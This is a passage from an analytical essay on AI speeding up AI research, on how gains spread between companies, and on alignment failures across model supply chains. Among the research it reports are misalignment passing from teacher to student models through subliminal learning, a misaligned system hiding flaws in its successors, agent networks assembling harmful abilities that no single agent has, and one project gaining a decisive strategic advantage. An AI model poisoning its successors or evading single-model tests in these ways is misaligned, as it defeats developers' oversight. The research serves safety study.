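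Critics also dispute the shape of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts because a company can't count on another jump like Mythos every year.

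Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the original index, found that the best score on it began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. METR's comparison period starts just before that change, so most of the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration in one of four capability measures, the one based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code.

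A faster pace alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration.

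Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including the grounds for attributing the gains to AI. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence. Its staff hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. The public evidence supports an increase in speed fairly well, but the claim that AI caused most of it rests largely on METR's judgement.

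The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when research moves at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says a private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, but the estimate could reasonably be 1.3 or 3, so it can't establish whether the company has passed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

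### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because researchers develop better algorithms and because companies train them with more computing power. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

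Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra computing for experiments, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. She means that each person does ten days of work in one day, which is worth more than having ten times as many people.

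Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times from the newest internal models, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match for her estimate. But her estimate is sensitive to the weight given to labour. Ho and Whitfill gave computing a weight of two-thirds in research spending and labour one-third. With those weights, the required increase is the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for harder ideas. Because this range is so wide, the match doesn't provide much support for either figure.

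### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace of research need not lead to further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much research effort each improvement in AI would have to add for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their calculation, published in September 2026, before METR's assessment, covers only the software loop and assumes no growth in human staff or computing power.

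Their calculation has three inputs:

- *How much capability better algorithms bring.* Across past models, one more point on the Epoch index has required about 15% more training computing. The calculation assumes that better algorithms can replace computing, so a point also requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
- *How much harder ideas get to find.* The calculation sets r, the returns to research effort, at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, a company whose algorithms have become 15% more efficient needs 15% more research effort to keep improving them at the same rate.
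- *How much research effort one more point adds.* Nobody has measured this well, so Cunningham and colleagues work out the value it would need.

Progress accelerates if one more point on the index adds more than 15% to research effort, and continues at a constant rate if it adds exactly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition for acceleration if switching to Opus 4.8 made the company's research over 15% more productive.

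Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required a gain of about 9.4 times.

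Even 9% is generous, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and covers only human labour, while research also needs computing. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by about 59%, or only 3% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. With the same growth in research effort, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect give quite different results:

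| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research effort (r) | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the generous 9% figure would already exceed the threshold, but the more cautious 3% figure would not. So the finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is plausible but far from certain. Recent growth in research effort could also raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than assumed but algorithms haven't improved faster than assumed, r is lower than one.

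That same growth is also a reason to expect each new point to add more research effort than the last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the effect, based on how many more AI researchers would be as useful as a better model. Older data imply that one extra point is worth roughly as much as running 15% to 30% more of them. A company that spends 10% of its research budget on running AI would then gain only 1.5% to 3% in total effort from an extra point. To gain 15%, it would have to spend at least half of its budget this way, and no public data show what share companies spend now. A better model helps more when AI does a larger share of the work. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

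Staff reports don't yet show such an increase. The speedup they describe rose from about fourfold in March to about 12-fold by early November. At the rate of 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's chart, Anthropic's score would have risen by around 17 points in seven months. A threefold gain over 17 points is less than 7% per point. This is only a rough check, because the two reports came from different questions and the later one was informal. Still, reported speed can rise sharply while the gain per point stays fairly constant, because the models themselves are improving so quickly.

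METR's finding is consistent with the calibration, because progress can run at twice its former pace without meeting the condition for continued acceleration, especially while a company keeps adding chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues also place current gains below the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

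### What the figures say about the locus

All these figures describe a whole company, including its people, its AI agents, and the chips and software it buys from other firms. Most measures don't track where an idea came from. If a researcher at Anthropic asks Claude to implement a method from a university paper, the code counts as Claude's and the better model counts as Anthropic's progress. METR's doubling, like the estimates of r, therefore doesn't show how fast the company would improve alone.

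Nearly all the detailed data come from two of the largest developers. Google has said it uses AI to varying degrees in almost all work that involves code, but that does not measure speed. Chan and colleagues call company reporting incomplete and uneven. There is even less information about universities, small developers and chip designers. Chip research had by far the greatest weight in Davidson and colleagues' network model, so a modest speed-up there could matter more than a large one in software. These figures would not include it.

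Activity on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is developed, is one sign of wider AI use. Developers made about a billion changes to code there in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. As with the lines of code counted at Anthropic, many of these changes may be worth little, but the surge in code extends far beyond the companies that report on themselves.

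Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that some of what it knows about speeding up research would work at other companies, and that some of its rivals don't know it yet.

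## How gains spread between companies and when a leader pulls away

Anthropic's redactions slow its rivals only as long as the redacted knowledge stays inside the company. Rivals can gain knowledge by reading papers, hiring staff, buying access to a model, downloading another company's model or training on its answers. If knowledge spreads through these channels about as fast as companies produce it, the industry improves together, but if it spreads more slowly, the company in front can pull away.

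### How improvements leave a company

Published research spreads ideas even when it leaves out many details. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model, and some used several times less computing power for training. Once a company knows that an approach works, it can commit people and chips to it with less fear of a dead end.

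Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that researchers also move from the biggest developers to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral AI. But pay encourages moves in the opposite direction, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The leading companies may therefore gain more knowledge from staff moves than they lose.

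A company that sells access to a model also helps other developers do research, since they can use the model to write and test their own code. This help is getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology. Buyers still depend on the seller, which can withdraw the model or withhold a better one.

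Shared tools make it easy to switch between sellers of AI models. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying a new model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, the day it went on sale in October. He used a program he had written earlier, which works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Hanson had named shared standards among the things that narrow the gap between competitors.

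Moonshot released the weights of the same model twelve days later. People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own or rented chips, train it further, and keep using it whatever the developer does next. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. But companies can stop releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu went the other way, from closed to open models, after DeepSeek's success.

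In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers and completed tasks of a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher's weights can stay secret because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI compares versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the teacher scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. So a student has to be fairly large to learn most of what the teacher can do.

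Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power. But in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a gap of that size. Distilled models also do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also has to learn by trial and error, which takes computing power and training environments that another model's answers don't provide.

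### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team can pay for an expensive answer once and then reuse it.

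A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic attributes the narrower gap to distillation and to loopholes in American export controls. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot credits new designs for its Kimi K3 model, including a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. All of these parties have something at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Moonshot has an incentive to present its work as original.

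She Zongming's Chinese-language column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the American view, because Moonshot improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. But for about two months after they did so, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models, which made some people suspect that they had depended on distillation all along. Neither observation is strong evidence either way, because a developer can keep using answers it collected earlier, and a two-month pause between flagship models is not unusual.

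The estimate of what distillation saves is more informative. If distillation cuts the computing a company needs to a quarter, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing would still have to make up a factor of 2.5 in other ways. That fits the view of distillation as one important factor among several, although the evidence behind the estimate is thin. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the developers can do.

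Distillation also passes gains in one direction. The student learns from the teacher, but the teacher's developer gets nothing back unless the student's developer publishes its methods or weights. In the network model, two technologies can sustain each other's acceleration only if each helps the other. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will remain dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. Chinese companies that publish their weights give something back, since American developers can study the models and copy what is new in them.

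### What keeps gains inside a company

Rivals have to repeat expensive research because the leaders keep their methods secret. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If they could copy the leaders' methods, they would need far fewer experiments. A rival that learned on release day exactly how a new model worked would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving.

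If a developer uses its best model only internally, nobody outside the company can buy, download or distil it, though staff can still leave and take their knowledge with them. The model may also speed up the developer's research while rivals have to work with older models.

Feedback from users gives companies with many users another advantage that is hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies agent tasks as the first clear technical area where closed models could dominate open ones, possibly because developers of closed models can train them continuously on this feedback. A company that publishes a model's weights doesn't normally see how people use the copies they download.

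Computing power can't leak from one company to another. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google leads, with about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

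Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so ownership figures make them look much smaller than they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers actually use, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Developer | Computing used in December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
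|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

By these estimates, OpenAI used about 28% of the five companies' total computing. To match the other four combined, it would have needed 2.5 times as much computing, or algorithms 2.5 times as efficient as theirs. The intervals are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. The figures include computing used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025.

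Renting gives companies that couldn't build their own data centres access to computing power, but it makes them depend on competitors. Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Google develops its own leading models. SpaceX now rents chips to both Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic began to pull ahead, Google could in principle keep more of its chips for itself once existing contracts allowed. For now, chip owners profit from renting to whichever developer is growing fastest.

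### How far behind open-weight models are

One measure of how fast gains spread is the time it takes for a model that anyone can download to match the best one on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

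The lag depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, but the lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

On a different index, Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, with a score gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at around three months, so there is no sign that open models are steadily catching up or falling behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a gap that also narrowed and widened in earlier years. On its average of four tests, the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. No open model closed that gap until July 2024, and by then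 OpenAI had released GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024.

The lag is longer for some abilities. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a range of four to seven months for cybersecurity, based on slightly older open models. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the cybersecurity gap seems to have narrowed.

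Overall indexes may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. A likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only about 110 data points.

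All these measurements are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 contrasts them with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. For K3.1 Pro, the forward-looking gap is the time until an open-weight model scores 368, which nobody knows yet. It could be much longer than three months if the leaders' AI speeds up their research more than the followers' AI speeds up theirs.

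The measurements also count the gap from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, used scores for models that the company hadn't released. If a developer works with a new model for two months before selling it, an open model that is three months behind the public version is five months behind the developer. The follower may hold models back too, which reduces the hidden part of the gap. But a company trying to attract users from the leader has a strong reason to release its best work quickly, while the leader can wait. So the true gap is probably larger than the public one.

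A company that wants to pull away has to outpace other closed developers as well as open-weight models. On the day K3.1 Pro went on sale, Willison listed scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, K3.1 Pro had 55, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. At least in public, the three American companies were very close.

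### What a three-month lag is worth

The faster AI improves, the more a given lead in time is worth. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, roughly its recent pace, and a follower is always three months behind. The leader's algorithms are then 3^0.25, or about 1.3, times as efficient as the follower's. If progress becomes ten times as fast, efficiency triples about every five weeks, and the same three-month lag makes the leader's algorithms 3^2.5, or nearly 16, times as efficient. The leader could then run almost 16 times as many AI researchers as a follower with the same number of chips.

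If the leader also has two months of unreleased progress, the real lag is five months and the gap at the faster pace is about 97-fold. Based on computing figures for the end of 2025, OpenAI would have needed algorithms 2.5 times as efficient as its rivals' to match the other four developers combined. At today's pace, that would take a lead of about ten months, or one month at ten times the pace.

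These figures assume that the lag stays the same while everything else speeds up. Followers have AI too, and if it helps them to copy ten times as fast, the three months shrink to about nine days:

| Pace of progress | Lag | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Today's (threefold a year) | 3 months | 1.3-fold |
| Twice today's | 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| Ten times today's | 3 months | 16-fold |
| Ten times today's | 9 days | 1.3-fold |

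In the last row, every company improves ten times as fast, but the leader is no further ahead than before. Anything that speeds up copying pushes the industry in this direction. Copying could speed up if leaders released models sooner or sold access to their best research agents, if more staff changed jobs, or if AI agents worked out a rival's methods from its products.

The outcome may well fall between the two extremes because some steps in copying are harder to speed up than others. Suppose a follower now needs one month to work out how a new model was made and two months to train its own. If AI makes the first step ten times as fast but the training run still takes two months, the total lag falls only from three months to 2.1. If the leader is also improving at ten times today's pace, that lag equals 21 months of progress at today's pace, seven times the current gap. The leader also has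 to wait for training runs, but it doesn't have to wait for another company's model to appear first.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take over the world. Kokotajlo was answering people who expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth that trade and theft would spread across many projects, and coalitions that would keep any leader in check. If technology advances 10 times as fast as before, a lead of 3 years could be enough, and at 100 times as fast, 0.3 years could be enough. Both leads equal about 30 years of progress at the old pace. A project could preserve such a lead partly by hoarding its innovations.

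By that standard, today's lags are far from decisive. A three-month lead would equal 30 years of earlier progress only if technology advanced 120 times as fast. At ten times the old pace, it would equal two and a half years. The comparison is loose because Kokotajlo was considering a state's technology as a whole, and a lead in AI might matter more or less. Turning better algorithms into factories or weapons also takes time.

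The argument doesn't hold if leaks speed up tenfold or more along with everything else. Kokotajlo later called one of its key steps flawed, because wider sharing between projects during a takeoff makes a decisive lead less likely, but he still believed that a slow takeoff could produce one. The outcome therefore depends largely on whose research gets faster. If better AI speeds up research everywhere, followers can copy faster too. If the best AI stays inside the company that made it, only the leader speeds up. Ord notes that recursive improvement then widens the gap to a rival a few months behind and makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

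A leader would probably pull away first in its internal models. These could move much further ahead while the lag between models on sale stayed at three months. Outsiders would see the difference only when the company released one of the internal models or began using it in ways that affected the outside world.

### Whether the wider economy is speeding up AI

In the economy-wide loop, better AI raises output, which pays for more AI. The financial half of this loop is easy to see, because AI companies' revenue has soared and they spend much of it on computing, though investors still provide part of the money. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about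 $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

There is much less evidence that AI has raised output at the firms that buy it. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on their firms' productivity or employment. Executives may miss small effects or not know how much their staff use AI. But if AI were already making most firms much more productive, far more executives should have noticed.

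Software companies should be among the first to benefit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. If coding activity did rise by 180%, the elasticity of releases with respect to coding activity is about 0.25. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and put the parts together. Anthropic similarly reports eight times as much code per engineer but only about twice the pace of progress.

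This is a weak link in the economy-wide loop. The loop through a single AI company's revenue can still run, because customers can pay for AI before it makes them more productive, for instance while they are learning to use it. But they are unlikely to keep increasing their spending for years without some return. Revenue and investment are paying for faster AI development, but these data don't yet show the further boost that should come from a more productive economy. That boost may appear later, since firms often need years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

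Investors are already funding new companies created to automate AI research. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up led by Richard Socher, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to develop self-improving AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several other senior researchers are leaving to found Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led its funding. Google is losing the researchers but is backing the new company and supplying it with computing power, so it may still benefit from what they find.

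## Alignment failures that no single system causes

Companies that build on each other's models, data and tools can produce harm that none of them intended, because no single set of intentions governs the whole process. Suppose a data supplier uses AI to write cheap training examples, a developer uses them to train a model that scores well on tests, and a bank uses the model to approve loans quickly. Even if each firm's AI does exactly what the firm asked, the bank may turn away people who would have repaid, and no firm has an obviously misaligned system to fix.

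Harm that no single system causes can come from abilities that agents have only when they work together, from flaws that one model passes to another, from gaps between agents' duties, or from competition between their owners.

### Abilities that exist only in combination

Developers usually test what one model can do. But in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this patchwork AGI and expect it because cheap specialised agents are often better value than one expensive general agent, and because shared communication standards let agents find each other and delegate work.

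One example is a financial report that none of the four agents involved could have produced alone. Agent A manages the job. It assigns agent B to search for market news and company filings, and agent C to extract figures such as revenue from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code that looks for trends in the figures. Agent A then turns the results into a summary.

Suppose four agents can each do only one part of a job, and each does its part correctly 90% of the time. Together they would succeed about 66% of the time, but any one of them tested on the whole job would always fail. If the job were a cyberattack, each developer could truthfully report that its agent was unable to carry it out.

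Testing groups of agents is difficult because there are so many possible groups. A hundred agents can form about 3.9 million groups of four, and customers decide which agents work together. A network's abilities can also change suddenly. If agents B, C and D are already on the market, a better version of agent A might be enough to give the network a new ability, and A's developer might think of it as a scheduling tool. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents could hire people for the few steps they can't do themselves.

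Some evidence suggests that tests of single models can miss harm that models can do in combination. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Erik Jones and colleagues, which found that attackers could combine models that were each safe alone to complete harmful tasks that neither could do reliably. But a person planned the combination in that case, so it doesn't show that dangerous abilities will appear in a network unplanned.

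Combining agents also doesn't always help. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites research in which one agent often did as well as a group running on the same model, and coordination made agents less accurate on tasks with steps in a fixed order. Single models have also become more general. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models managed only software tasks that take people less than three hours. Public models now manage much longer tasks, so fewer jobs need a group of agents with different skills.

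The hypothesis is more convincing when agents have access to different things. One agent may be able to read a company's files, another to spend its money and a third to operate its laboratory. Greater intelligence alone doesn't give a model any of these powers, but a group of agents can have all three.

A tester could check whether an ability belongs to a combination of agents by giving the task to each agent alone, then to the full group, and then to the group with each member removed in turn. If only the full group succeeds, no test of a single agent would have revealed the ability. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and watching for groups that keep working together. This would require access to traffic between many companies' agents, which no single developer has.

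### Flaws that pass from model to model

Developers use existing models to write training examples for new ones, filter their data and grade their answers. A flaw in the older model can pass to the newer one this way, and then to whatever the newer one helps to train. Research on *subliminal learning* shows that removing every training example that looks bad can fail to prevent this.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment works. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same base model as the teacher. It never sees the instruction about owls, but it often names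 the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

Misalignment can pass to a student in the same way. According to Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Cloud and colleagues found that students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning. Askin and colleagues then tested other ways for a teacher to influence a student. They first trained versions of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, to give harmful answers on one kind of task, such as medical advice. They used these as teachers for fresh copies of the original model, and gave the students only harmless requests during training. Before training, 6.7% of the original model's answers were misaligned, compared with 83.3% of the teachers' answers. The students ended up in between:

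| What the student learned from | Misaligned answers after training on varied harmless requests | After training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word fragment | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In the second row, the student never trained on anything the teacher had written. With another model, Askin and colleagues also removed the student's own misaligned answers before each training step, and just as much misalignment passed to the student. They conclude that a developer has to know whether the teacher is aligned, because checking the data isn't enough. Good behaviour also passed from teacher to student, and misaligned students trained with an aligned teacher returned almost to normal.

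Cloud and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student through number lists only when the two shared a base model. Copies of a model have the same internal arrangement, so a small change that makes the student continue number lists like the teacher can also move it towards the teacher's preferences. As evidence for this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a shift in a model's internal activity that represented a preference helped predict number lists from the same model, but was less reliable for lists from a different one.

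Newer experiments show that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference even when the two do not share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes training many pairs of small models and comparing each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. Some preferences also passed between two model families. The models were tiny and the preferences harmless, so the results provide little evidence about how often serious misalignment would pass between two companies' large models.

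The risk therefore depends on which models share a base. Versions of the same open-weight model do, and the firms that customise them may train them on each other's outputs. A Chinese developer that distils Claude into its own model starts from a different base, so flaws that are not visible in Claude's answers should usually transfer only weakly, although the new model can still copy any that are visible.

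The training method also affects how strongly a student model picks up its teacher's preferences. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. Students whose parameters could all change named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% when the experimenters trained only a very small add-on, a common way to customise a model with little compute. Tang and colleagues also found the effect without such add-ons, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had argued that it exists only with them.

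A flaw that passes down a long chain should fade if nothing reinforces it. In the first row of the table, training on varied requests passed on about two-thirds of the teacher's extra misalignment. If every later student inherited two-thirds of its own teacher's extra misalignment, the third in the chain would give misaligned answers about 29% of the time, and later ones would approach the original 6.7%. Nobody has measured such a chain. Developers also reward some behaviours during training, which can make a flaw grow.

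This happened at OpenAI with a harmless flaw. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins. The company had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the scoring system for it happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit spread to ordinary responses, and some of these became training data, which strengthened the habit. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it was already training its next model, GPT-5.5, which had the habit too.

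OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the scoring system, the training data and the user traffic for several generations of models. If one company had written the scoring system, another had sold the outputs as training data and a third had trained the next model, each would have had only part of the evidence. The third company could have deleted the goblins it found without learning why they kept appearing, and the first might never have heard about them.

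Chan and colleagues warn of a more serious version inside one company, where a misaligned system that helps build its successors could "poison" their development. It might deliberately insert and hide flaws, and successors that share its base would be especially likely to inherit its traits. Inheritance is therefore probably strongest within a single company, but the company can also compare generations, go back to an older model and stop the next training run. In a supply chain, the flaw may be weaker and accidental, but no one can recall every model that has inherited it.

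A developer can test a supplier's data by training two copies of its own model, one on that data and one on similar data from a source it trusts, and comparing how they behave on unrelated questions. The test would have to use the same base model and training method the developer plans to use, because both strongly affect the result.

### Gaps between agents' duties

A group of agents can also produce a bad outcome when each does its own job and none is responsible for checking the combined result. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a patient with untreated sepsis would die.

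The instructions set two conflicting goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The program's final test used 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal mattered more.

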